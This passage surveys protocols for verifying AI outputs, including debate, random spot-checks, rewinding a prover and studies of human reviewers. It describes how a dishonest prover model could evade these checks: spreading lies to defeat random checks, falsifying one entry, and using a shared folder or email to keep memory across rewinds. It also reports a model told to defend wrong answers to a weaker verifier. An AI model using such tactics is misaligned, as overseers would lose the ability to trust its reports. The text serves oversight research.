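| Papers said to qualify, out of 99 | Fewest false claims if the conclusion is false | Chance that one random check finds one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
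| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 75 | 26 | 35% | 2.9 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

### How much work this saves

Whether a paper is correct can be too hard for a person to judge in one step, so the claim that it is correct may need to be split again. If every claim splits into 99 subclaims, three levels of splitting produce 99<sup>3</sup>, or 970,299, claims at the bottom. If the sensitivity is 4 at every level, the critic moves from a false claim to a false subclaim with a probability of at least 1/4. A single debate that starts from a false claim therefore ends at a false claim with a probability of at least 1/64.

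With q subclaims per split and d levels, there are q<sup>d</sup> claims at the bottom, while catching a lie takes roughly ρ<sup>d</sup> debates. In this example, the verifier needs 191 debates, each with one human verdict, for a 95% chance of catching a lie. The prover has to answer only 297 subclaims per debate. In doubly-efficient debate, a single human verdict would be enough, but the prover would first have to write out all 970,299 claims.

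These figures assume that the person never makes a mistake. If she wrongly rejects a true claim 2% of the time, and a single rejection makes the prover lose, an honest prover gets through all 191 debates only about 2% of the time. The verifier could allow some rejections, but she would then have to distinguish a true answer, which is rejected in 2% of debates, from a false one, which may be rejected in only 3.5%. If her mistakes are independent, she needs roughly 1,300 debates to judge both true and false answers correctly 95% of the time. That is far fewer than 970,299, but still a lot of human work for one answer.

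Li and colleagues prove that an honest prover always wins if it can answer the subclaims and find splits below the sensitivity limit. The critic can use the same simple procedure against every prover, whereas in prover-estimator debate the best estimator depends on the prover's strategy. The researchers expect this difference to make training much easier, but they haven't tested it.

### When every step must hold

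If the prover says that all n steps of a proof hold, changing any one of them to false changes the verdict. Each step is therefore a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of at least 1. The total is n, so if one step is false, a random check finds that step with probability only 1/n.

Splitting the proof into levels doesn't help. A proof of 1,024 steps could be split in half ten times. Both halves of each split must hold, so the sensitivity is 2 and the work required is about 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, the same as the number of steps. With q parts per split and d levels, the sensitivity ρ is q, so ρ<sup>d</sup> equals q<sup>d</sup>, and the protocol saves no work over searching every step.

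Refuting a proof takes much less work. If the prover's claim is that a proof fails and that step 700 is the only false step, then step 700 is the only sensitive block, so the sensitivity is 1 and the critic can go straight to it. But this requires a prover that can identify the false step, which no one can do in an obfuscated argument.

A better protocol can't avoid this cost if it learns about human judgment only by asking for verdicts. Li and colleagues prove that if every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and every claim at the bottom asks a different question, then a checker that is wrong with a probability of at most ε needs at least

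(1 − 2ε)ρ<sup>d</sup>

verdicts. For the proof with 1,024 steps and a 5% chance of error, that is at least 922. The proof uses the liar's side of the definition. The liar can spread its lies so that each claim at the bottom is false with a probability of at most 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>, and m questions then find a false one with a probability of at most m/ρ<sup>d</sup>. This is true even if the checker can see the whole argument and has an honest critic to help.

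The lower bound counts the critic's questions to the human-judgment oracle as well as the verifier's. In practice, the critic predicts what a person would say instead of asking, so people can answer far fewer questions than the bound if a critic handles the rest. This is why the ledger debate could find one wrong entry out of 1,024 with a single check by the treasurer: the opponent had already added up the ledger.

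A protocol could still do better by using something other than verdicts. In classical interactive proofs, the verifier's calculation is open to inspection, and the protocols exploit its internal structure. Li and colleagues doubt that this will work for people, because someone would essentially have to "read the code" of human judgment. They also suggest using the critic's ability to solve the same problems as the prover. Barnes hopes for a protocol that can detect when the models understand an argument well enough to notice any part that is wrong. A mathematician who can quickly see whether a proposed lemma is right doesn't need to search a proof at random.

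### Which arguments are stable enough?

Li and colleagues defend the sensitivity limit as a natural restriction. They write that one should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgments if a single wrong judgment would overturn it. This is convincing in the case of the 50 papers. If a reviewer judges each paper correctly 99% of the time, she gets all 50 right only about 61% of the time. When 66 papers support the assumption, though, at least 17 of her verdicts would have to be wrong to change the result. Researchers who combine many studies already do something similar by leaving out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

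The defense doesn't apply to a formal proof. One wrong step would ruin the proof, but a proof assistant checks each step with almost no chance of error, so this fragility is harmless. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs of mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the fuzzier ones. A proof in ordinary prose is harder to handle. A reader who judges each step correctly 99.9% of the time will judge all the steps of a 1,024-step proof correctly only 36% of the time, so some suspicion is reasonable. But the proof would fail the sensitivity limit even if it were correct, and an honest prover may have no other argument to offer.

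Whether an argument about computer code is stable depends on what the prover claims. The claim "This program gives the right result on most ordinary inputs" can rest on many tests, and one faulty test hardly matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have this kind of evidence in mind when they say that the prover should supply good test coverage. But the claim "Nobody can use this program to open a file outside the folder" is false if there is even one way around the program's check. A thousand successful tests don't make that claim stable, because an attacker could still use a path that nobody tested.

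Sometimes the prover can make a claim stable by weakening it. In the audit report, the claim that all 1,024 payments were proper has a sensitivity of 1,024. The claim that at least 95% were proper is false only if at least 52 were improper, so its sensitivity is about 20. The weaker claim may be enough for a general review of the charity's bookkeeping, but not for a donor who wants to know whether the director's brother got any money.

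The prover can also add evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that taking a majority vote over enough independent pieces of evidence for each claim can make an unstable argument stable. However, their protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. An invoice, a ledger entry and a line in the annual report look like three independent pieces of evidence that the charity paid a supplier, but if the invoice is forged and a clerk copied the other two from it, all three are wrong.

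Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in the physics trials might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. But she also mentions a likely counterexample, a model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation. It may correctly infer what a sentence means from patterns across millions of other sentences, but have no compact, stable argument that would show a person it is right.

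## Choosing claims at random, without an opponent

A critic, a debating opponent and an estimator are all second models, and the verifier depends on their skill. She doesn't need one if she picks the claims herself. For example, the treasurer could number the claims in the audit report, use a random number generator to choose some, and check those.

The model has to finish the report before she draws the invoices to check. With advance access to her selection, it could make sure those invoices were genuine. The draw also has to be random, because a model that has learned she always checks the largest payments could put its errors in the small ones.

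### How many checks are enough

Suppose a fraction ε of the claims is false. One random check misses the false claims with probability 1 − ε, so k independent checks all miss them with probability

(1 − ε)<sup>k</sup>.

If a fraction ε of the claims are false, the probability that k random checks find none of them is (1 − ε)^k. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this must be at most 0.05, so k must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε), or about 3/ε when ε is small. The treasurer needs 59 checks if 5% of the claims are false, and about 3,000 if one in 1,000 is false.

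The formula doesn't include the length of the report, so if 5% of the claims are false, 59 checks are enough whether the report makes 1,000 claims or a million. A single false claim is harder to find in a longer report because it is a smaller fraction of the claims. As with the one forged invoice among 1,024, the treasurer would have to check almost every claim to be fairly sure of finding it.

A report that passes 59 checks can still contain false claims, but one with at least 5% false claims would probably have failed.

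### When the reviewer makes mistakes

So far, the treasurer has judged every claim correctly. Suppose that she wrongly fails a true claim 1% of the time, and that one failure is enough to reject the report. A report without a single error then survives 59 checks with probability 0.99<sup>59</sup>, or about 55%. The more checks she makes, the worse this gets:

| Share of claims that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance that a wholly correct report survives that many checks |
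|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 87% |
| 5% | 59 | 55% |
| 1% | 299 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | practically zero |

She may also overlook errors. If she recognizes a false claim only 90% of the time, each check finds one with probability 0.9ε instead of ε, and she needs 66 checks instead of 59.

She could allow a few failures. If she mistakenly rejects 1% of true claims, about 1% of her checks fail in a correct report and about 6% fail in a report where 5% of the claims are false. If she makes 130 checks and accepts the report when at most three fail, she reaches the right verdict on either report about 95% of the time. This more than doubles the work, and it only helps if her mistakes are independent. If she misreads the same confusing invoice format every time, the failures will come in clusters.

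### Accumulating evidence up to a threshold

Zhang and colleagues designed a protocol for one person and one language model that takes both kinds of mistake into account. The person sets two targets in advance: δ, the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim, and γ, the highest acceptable chance of rejecting a true one. The review then works like this:

1. The person starts with an evidence value of 1.
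2. In each round, she chooses something to check, and the model supplies the details she needs.
3. If the check fails, she rejects the claim.
4. If the check passes, she divides the evidence value by q̄, an upper limit on the chance that a false claim would have passed.
5. She accepts the claim once the evidence value reaches 1/δ. If she runs out of rounds before that, she rejects it.

With δ at 5%, the threshold is 20. If 5% of the claims in a report are false and the treasurer makes no mistakes, q̄ is 0.95, so each passed check multiplies the evidence by about 1.05. After 59 passes, the evidence reaches 20.6. This is the earlier formula rewritten so that she can combine strong and weak checks and stop as soon as she has enough evidence.

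Stopping early doesn't weaken the guarantee. If a gambler starts with $1 and plays only games that are fair or worse, the chance of ever having $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter which games the gambler picks or when they leave. The evidence for a false claim behaves the same way. It is divided by q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise drops to zero, so on average it never rises.

The person's own mistakes enter through q̄. If a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q, and she performs the check correctly with probability at least c, then

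q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

She may also want to follow up on something suspicious in the model's answers. Nobody knows how likely such a question is to expose a false claim, so passing it provides no evidence by itself. Zhang and colleagues' method lets her mix random questions with follow-ups. If each question has a one-in-five chance of being random and is otherwise a follow-up, every pass counts as evidence, but only about a fifth as much as a pass in a fully random review.

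The conference schedule shows how quickly the number of checks grows. A schedule with ten sessions has 100 requirements. Each session has one, that its speakers and room are available. Each of the 45 pairs of sessions has two, that they don't clash over a room and that they don't clash over a speaker. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, a random check has a 1% chance of picking it. If the organizer performs each check correctly 90% of the time and wants δ to be 5%, she needs 332 passed checks, or 1,663 if only a fifth of her questions are random. In the example, she has time for only 20, so she would reject every schedule, good or bad.

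Going through the whole list once would take only 100 checks. But if she gets each check right 90% of the time, her chance of getting all 100 right is about 0.003%, so she would need a way to recheck failures.

### Several small checks or one large one

The schedule is hard to check because a conflict affects only one requirement out of 100. In other tasks, a single error shows up in many different checks. Suppose a model multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, and gives C as the result. Freivalds published a quick test of such results in 1977. The verifier picks a random list t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct. If C has even one wrong entry, the two differ with probability at least one half. Five tests, each with a new random t, all miss the error with probability at most 1 in 32.

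Zhang and colleagues use this test to compare several small checks with a single large one that takes the same total effort. Suppose that each small check, performed correctly, exposes a false claim with probability h. The person performs each one correctly with probability c, and the model supplies adequate details with probability a. A review with n small checks meets both targets if

(1 − ch)<sup>n</sup> ≤ δ and (ac)<sup>n</sup> ≥ 1 − γ.

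A large check that covers everything exposes every error if the person performs it correctly. When she does so with probability C and the model's details are always adequate, the large check meets both targets if 1 − C ≤ δ and C ≥ 1 − γ. The small checks are better when they meet both targets and the large check misses at least one.

In the worked example, the matrices have 20 rows and 20 columns, δ is 5% and γ is 10%. The large check is to redo the multiplication.

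| | Redo the multiplication | Five small checks | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of accepting a false result, at most | 6.2% | 3.3% | 5% |
| Chance of accepting a true result, at least | 93.8% | 91.1% | 90% |

The small checks work better here, but a true result must pass all five, so the person has to perform each one correctly about 99% of the time, compared with 95% for the large check. Each small check also gets only a fifth of the effort. Splitting therefore helps only if it makes each check much easier. An expert who can reliably perform the large check gains nothing from splitting.

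These percentages come from an assumed formula for how effort, expertise and mental load affect reliability, not from measurements of people. If the mental load of the large check were half as high as assumed, the large check would also meet both targets, accepting a false result at most 3.4% of the time and a true one at least 96.6% of the time.

### Simulations with models in both roles

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which a second language model replaced the person as verifier. The prover answered a multiple-choice question and listed subclaims that the verifier could check. The verifier then accepted the answer, rejected it or challenged its weakest part. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged. The researchers used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and 513 even harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

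| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
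| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

Haiku was a useful verifier on GPQA Diamond, but on the harder questions it accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. The researchers suggest that it may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only what it partly understood. GPT-5.5 and Gemini did better on these questions, but only 59% of the accepted answers were right.

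In another test on GPQA Diamond, Sonnet knew the right answer but had instructions to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. When the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defense, Haiku accepted 18, a difference that could be due to chance.

None of this tests the protocol's guarantee, because the verifier didn't draw checks at random or count evidence up to a threshold. But it does show that someone can talk with a model and feel they have reviewed its answer when they haven't. An answer that holds up under some plausible questions may still be wrong, and on hard topics the questions may not separate right answers from wrong ones at all.

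### Outputs that tolerate a few wrong judgments

Random checks work well when a wrong answer requires many false claims. Chen and colleagues build their protocols around this condition. They consider a computation in which a person answers many questions, and call it ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of her answers never changes the output.

Take the review of 5,000 studies on caffeine and learning, in which people decide whether each study has a clear flaw. Suppose the conclusion stays the same even if 5% of these decisions are wrong. A prover that reports the opposite conclusion must then have falsified more than 250 decisions, and random checks can find one of them. The most economical protocol has these steps:

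1. The prover carries out the whole review and records every question for a person together with the answer it expects her to give.
2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record. After that, it can't change an entry without the verifier noticing.
3. It proves to an algorithm that a record with this fingerprint leads to the stated conclusion. The proof is short, and the algorithm doesn't need to read the record.
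4. The verifier draws 2/ε entries at random, here 40, and the prover reveals them.
5. A person answers these 40 questions. If all her answers match the record, the verifier accepts.

The algorithm checks everything mechanical, such as whether the prover considered every study and calculated the average correctly. The person judges only whether each of the 40 studies has a clear flaw. If the conclusion is false, the chance that all 40 checks miss the false entries is at most 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 13%. With 59 checks, this bound drops to 5%. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment, but also an opponent able to find a false entry.

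The fingerprint is secure only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against any prover, but it needs more human judgments when later questions depend on earlier answers.

They defend robustness much as Li and colleagues defend the sensitivity limit in debate. But when the condition fails in the debate protocols, an honest prover with a fragile argument may lose, whereas here a dishonest prover may win. Suppose only 49 of 99 papers support a statistical assumption. The prover can falsify a single entry to claim a majority of 50, and a random check finds that entry only one time in 99. The computation isn't robust, but the treasurer can't tell, because she doesn't know that the true number is 49.

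For a simple majority, she can protect herself by requiring more supporting papers than a majority. If she accepts the assumption only when the record shows at least 66 supporting papers, a prover without a real majority would have to falsify at least 17 of the 99 entries, and 16 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding a false one. However, she would also reject an assumption that 55 papers support.

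Other tasks are harder to make robust. Chen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. One bad passage in 1,000 ruins the contract, and the prover can hide it with a single false entry. They suggest that redundancy could help, for example by asking several people about each passage and taking the majority answer. That protects against scattered mistakes but not against a prover that concentrates its false entries on one passage. If five people judge each passage, the record has 5,000 entries, and the prover has to falsify only three of them to hide a bad passage. Checking one random entry then finds a false one 0.06% of the time, compared with 0.1% when one person judges each passage. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn the idea of redundancy into a theory, and which realistic tasks are robust.

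The verifier also needs an exact description of the computation. The caffeine review has one, because its instructions specify which studies to leave out and how to combine the rest, but a request to judge whether the charity was well run does not. Chen and colleagues say it is an open problem how to handle tasks that people don't know how to do themselves.

### Why no such protocol works for every computation

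Suppose the question is whether the number of flawed studies among the 5,000 is even. Changing any one judgment changes the answer, so a dishonest prover has to falsify only one. A single prover can't help much here, because the verifier would have to ask about nearly all the studies to find the false judgment.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no protocol lets a single prover use a short proof to convince a verifier of the result of every computation that consults a random oracle. A random oracle gives a random answer to each new question and the same answer whenever that question is repeated, so nobody can predict one answer from the others. The result holds even if the verifier can question the prover back and forth and the protocol only has to stop provers with limited computing power.

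The theorem doesn't rule out a protocol for human judgment in particular. People's answers aren't random, and someone who has seen many of them can often predict the next. But a protocol that uses this predictability has to be based on some knowledge of how people judge.

Chen and colleagues show that if the oracle's answers are known to follow a polynomial of low degree, the verifier needs only one query, even when the computation isn't robust. Straight lines are the simplest example. Two different lines cross at most once, so if the prover's line is wrong, it is wrong at 999 or more of any 1,000 points, and one random check will almost certainly expose it. But the verifier must be able to query the oracle at any point, including points that don't correspond to a real question. A person judging whether numbered studies are flawed, for example, can't give a verdict for a point between study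 12 and study 13.

### Restoring the model to an earlier state

A random check is useful only if the prover fixed its answers beforehand. The protocol for the caffeine review ensures this with a cryptographic fingerprint. Guan and colleagues instead use what they call rewinding, which returns the model to an earlier state. This is possible because the model is software.

Suppose a model has prepared a false ledger, and the treasurer asks for entry 12 and then entry 700. If the model remembers the first question when it answers the second, it can choose a figure that fits its earlier answer and move the discrepancy to an entry she hasn't asked about. To prevent this, the operator saves the model's state when the ledger is ready and restores it between questions. Each answer then depends only on the saved state and one question, as if the model had written out a complete ledger in advance,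 even though it never sends one.

Cross-examination in debate uses copies of a debater for a similar purpose, but here there is no opponent to choose the questions. The protocol of Guan and colleagues works for robust computations and has these stages:

1. The prover works out the computation and prepares a record with all its steps and the claimed human answers. It encodes the record so that even a small inconsistency affects many positions.
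2. An algorithm reads a small number of positions, with the prover restored to the saved state before each one. This is enough to confirm that the steps lead from the claimed answers to the stated output.
3. The algorithm draws about 1.8/ε of the human questions at random and recovers the claimed answers from the record.
4. A person answers these questions, and the verifier accepts if all her answers match.

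The one-third limit on a cheating prover's chance of success holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power, because the protocol uses no cryptography. Guan and colleagues see this as an advantage, since cryptographic proof systems rest on unproven assumptions that AI is putting under increasing scrutiny.

Leaving out the cryptography also reduces the prover's work. In a separate test on a computation with no outside judgments, the prover ran about twice as fast as the one in Flock, a leading proof system that relies on cryptographic fingerprints.

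### An experiment with up to 67 million questions

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on a task based on the early debate experiment with handwritten digits. The oracle was an image classifier instead of a person, and like the network that judged those debates, it predicted a digit from six lit pixels. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from the same image and checked whether a majority of its predictions matched a proposed digit.

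The number of sets ranged from 2<sup>8</sup> (256) to 2<sup>26</sup> (about 67 million). The verifier needed a median of about 76 queries to the classifier, and this number hardly changed with the size of the computation. At the largest size, the verifier made 840,000 times fewer queries than the full computation.

The spot-check formula predicts this result. The majorities were clear enough that about 31% of the classifier's answers could change without affecting the output. The researchers wanted at most a 1 in 2<sup>41</sup> chance that every random check would miss a false output, and solving 0.69<sup>k</sup> ≤ 2<sup>−41</sup> for k gives 77 checks. A 95% chance of catching a false output would take nine.

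That difference would matter if a person replaced the classifier, which always gives the same answer to the same question. Suppose a person's answer differed from the prover's record 1% of the time for no good reason. Because one mismatch means rejection, an honest prover would pass nine checks about 91% of the time, but 76 checks only about 47% of the time.

The experiment mainly measured how much work the protocol takes, and the claim that it catches cheaters rests on the mathematical proof. The prover took about 60 times as long as running the computation alone. Guan and colleagues chose the 50 images partly for their robustness, so the results don't show how common robust tasks are. They also point out that, for a simple majority, the verifier could have estimated the result without the prover by asking the classifier about a similar number of random pixel sets. The protocol becomes useful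 when a computation does something more complicated with the answers, such as using them to decide what to ask next. They haven't tested it on such a task.

### Memory that survives a restart

The guarantee fails if the prover can save anything outside the state that the operator restores. Suppose the model in the ledger example can write to a shared folder. When the treasurer asks about entry 12, the model saves the question and its answer there. The operator then restores the model but not the folder, so the model can read the saved answer before answering the question about entry 700 and again make its answers consistent.

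The model could also carry information from one question to the next through an email account, a database or a second model that passes on messages. Many models now work as agents with access to such tools, so the operator would have to restore the entire environment or cut the model off from it during questioning. Guan and colleagues suggest running the prover on trusted hardware or in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose complete state the operator can save. A company that trains and runs its own models can do this. The treasurer, who reaches the model through a website, would have to take the company's word that it had restored the model between her questions.

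## How reliably people judge a single claim

The calculations so far mostly used reviewer error rates between 1% and 10% per check. Researchers have measured rates from about 1% to more than 50%, depending on the claim and on what the person sees along with it.

### One step of an argument about a film

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested this assumption. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotes from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, picked quotes that undermined the argument.

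The judges never saw the review, and each judgment covered one step. Some judges saw the main claim, the subclaims and the opposing quotes, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with the quotes for and against it, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Ought calls this factored evaluation. An argument passed only if every step passed.

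There were 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. In their longer form they had 4.2 steps on average, and each step received about 7.5 judgments. To get a verdict on a step, the researchers had to choose which of its estimates to use and how high that estimate had to be. The results depended heavily on this choice:

| Estimate used for each step | Pass mark | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | All verdicts that were right |
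|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile (almost the lowest) | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Median | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

With the best reported setting, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so 69% of its verdicts were right. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. The researchers chose this setting after seeing the data, which makes the result look better than it would on new arguments.

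The combined verdict was unreliable because people disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, so the average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even when the claim was false. The best setting therefore relied on the most skeptical judge of each step, who sometimes doubted true claims too. If all steps were equally hard and the errors were independent, accepting 10 of 24 true claims would mean that each step of a true argument passed about 81% of the time. At that rate, fewer than 2% of true 20-step arguments would pass.

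Ought examined nine false claims that passed under the middle setting. In eight, the judges didn't notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting subclaims were that the reviewer noticed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and no subclaim showed that the excitement was about its politics.

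Sometimes the excerpt was misleading. To support the claim that a film was about high-school activists, an expert quoted the review calling the characters "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and one of them was a college graduate. The opposing expert could quote only 200 characters, too few to make this clear. A longer excerpt might have prevented judges from making this mistake, but better judges would not have avoided it, because accepting the claim was sensible given the text on the screen.

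Ought's own employees wrote the claims and arguments, and some judges saw several steps of the same argument. Evans (2020) announced the results in a forum post, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. A reader, Wei Dai, later commented that the results did not seem very conclusive and that Ought did not seem to have published the further experiments it had planned.

### Subtasks that arrive with an answer

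In later experiments, a model split the questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split questions into subtasks, answer each one and rate its confidence. People then answered the subtasks on which its confidence was below 80%, and the model combined all the answers. They tested this on 191 questions on which the model had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on questions that required web searches, 25 points on questions about long texts and 18 points on very hard exam questions. Each of these gains was measured on about 30 questions or fewer.

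Accuracy didn't change on three tests of whether somebody was being deceptive. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model's subtasks focused on the topic of the conversation instead of deception. They didn't test this by trying better subtasks on the same questions.

In October, a much larger study by Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. Depending on the item, people judged whether an AI system's message was deceptive, decided whether a household robot should carry out a task, or answered a question about facts or customs. Three people judged each item without help, three with delegated subtasks, and three with a list of possible answers. Each group's verdict was its most common answer.

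In the delegation condition, Gemini 3 Flash split the task into subtasks and answered the ones it was confident about. The person could edit these answers and had to supply the missing ones. Gemini then split the unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a final response for the person to review.

Accuracy rose from 62.5% without help to 64.5% with delegation. But on the items that Gemini got wrong when it answered alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Scaled to 1,000 items, the published rates give these approximate numbers:

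| | Right when Gemini was right (635 items) | Right when Gemini was wrong (365 items) | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without help | 493 | 132 | 625 |
| People with delegated subtasks | 565 | 80 | 645 |

Although the total was higher, people with delegated subtasks corrected about 40% fewer of the model's mistakes. This matters for oversight because a reviewer improves on a model only by correcting its mistakes. People also became more willing to approve plans for the household robot, so accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 84.9%, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

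One likely reason is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to an answer they have already seen. In one dataset, which asks about customs in different cultures, Shi and colleagues found that Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks and had left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. So people were mostly reviewing the model's answers rather than doing part of the work themselves. This dataset supplied 31% of the items, and the share of subtasks already filled in may have been different in the others.

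In one case, people chose the better of two replies to a writer who worried that streaming audiences were changing the art. All three people without help chose the reply that the writer had preferred. With delegation, the first subtask asked which reply validated the concern with more empathy and detail, and another asked which was better overall. Gemini had filled in the other reply as the answer to both, and all three people with delegation chose it. They took 57 to 347 seconds, compared with 27 to 80 seconds for the people without help, so they weren't simply rushing.

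Subtasks can also mislead people when the model has the right answer. One question asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Gemini's answer was correct, but the people saw only its subtasks. Each person started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and they ended with three different wrong directors. One person had seen the right name as a low-confidence possibility in the first round, but it dropped out in the second.

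Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational. They recruited people for each condition in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or care. Also, the table sorts items by the answer Gemini gave when tested alone, which wasn't always the answer the person saw. On two datasets, Gemini could search the web during that test but not while it was helping people.

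The overall two-point gain is fragile. On the dataset about customs, the software at first discarded 25.8% of the answers from people without help because of their formatting, but almost none from people with delegation. This difference produced most of the apparent benefit of delegation on that dataset, and the researchers corrected it before publishing. The 14-point fall on Gemini's mistakes is harder to dismiss because the other form of help had a similar effect. When people saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason, their accuracy on Sonnet's mistakes fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

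### Legal requirements with quotes attached

A July experiment with court documents had a better result. When a debt collector sues somebody who doesn't respond, the court can grant a default judgment, which means the collector wins without a trial. Court staff must first check that the case meets a list of legal requirements. In Los Angeles, they have about four minutes to check each case, which is about 55 pages long.

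Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that checks each requirement separately. For each one, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", gives a short explanation, and quotes the lines it relied on. The reader can open the original page with each quote highlighted. For example, the assistant might report that the complaint dates the last payment to December 4, 2022, and show the sentence with that date.

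The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and assigned them at random to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with at most ten minutes for each. Students with the assistant made 62% fewer errors about the balance at the time the lender wrote off the debt, 47% fewer about the last payment and the legal deadline for suing, and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. They also spent 25.9% less time on the average requirement.

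An error here can mean missing a defect or rejecting a requirement that the case satisfied. The published rates imply the following counts for 204 reviews in each group:

| Requirement | Cases with a defect | Defects missed, without and with the assistant | Sound cases rejected, without and with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written-off balance | 14 | 3 and 2 | 26 and 9 |
| Last payment and deadline | 32 | 3 and 1 | 42 and 23 |
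| Debtor's address | 19 | 6 and 7 | 25 and 9 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 7 and 1 | 13 and 18 |

For the first three requirements, the students improved almost entirely by rejecting fewer sound cases. They missed 12 defects without the assistant and 10 with it, a difference too small to mean much. On the last requirement, they missed far fewer defects with the assistant but rejected more sound cases, so the total number of errors hardly changed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that cited quotes can improve completeness, but much weaker evidence about soundness because there were so few defects.

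Worledge and colleagues found that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and that its correct advice prevented more errors than its wrong advice caused. Students still sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a case that students without the assistant had judged correctly.

### Errors that researchers planted

Some researchers plant errors, as in the early tests of critiques. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) studied an AI system that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on their own. They then saw the system's scores and reasons and said how much they agreed with each one. The researchers had changed some scores by at least two points. They told the participants that the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

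The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. If a verifier in one of the protocols had the same overall rates, her objection to a claim would raise the odds that it was wrong more than fourfold, while her acceptance would lower them by only a little over a third. She would have to accept a claim several times, with independent mistakes, before her approval was strong evidence that the claim was right.

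The experts also rarely changed their own ratings, doing so in 21% of cases after seeing a planted error and in 17% after seeing a correct score. This isn't necessarily a problem, since an expert who spots a false score should usually keep her own. But a protocol should record whether she agrees with the claim, because changes to her own rating would be little evidence of whether she spotted an error.

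In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. Participants asked the agent to write short Python functions, then checked the results before handing them off. In a third of the tasks, the code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

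They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't expose the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

The researchers traced how far each attempt got. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did some checking beyond the required tests. In 40, the checking was relevant to a requirement of the task, and in 35 it produced evidence that exposed the defect. Participants didn't recognize what the evidence meant in five of these 35 cases. They recognized it in the other 30 and repaired the defect in 26 of them. Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test.

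Most failures therefore happened before people had any evidence to judge. When they did have evidence of the defect, they recognized the defect in 30 of 35 cases, which supports having a critic supply the evidence. However, they had produced that evidence themselves and probably had some idea of what they were looking for. Someone who receives a failing test from a critic may understand it less well.

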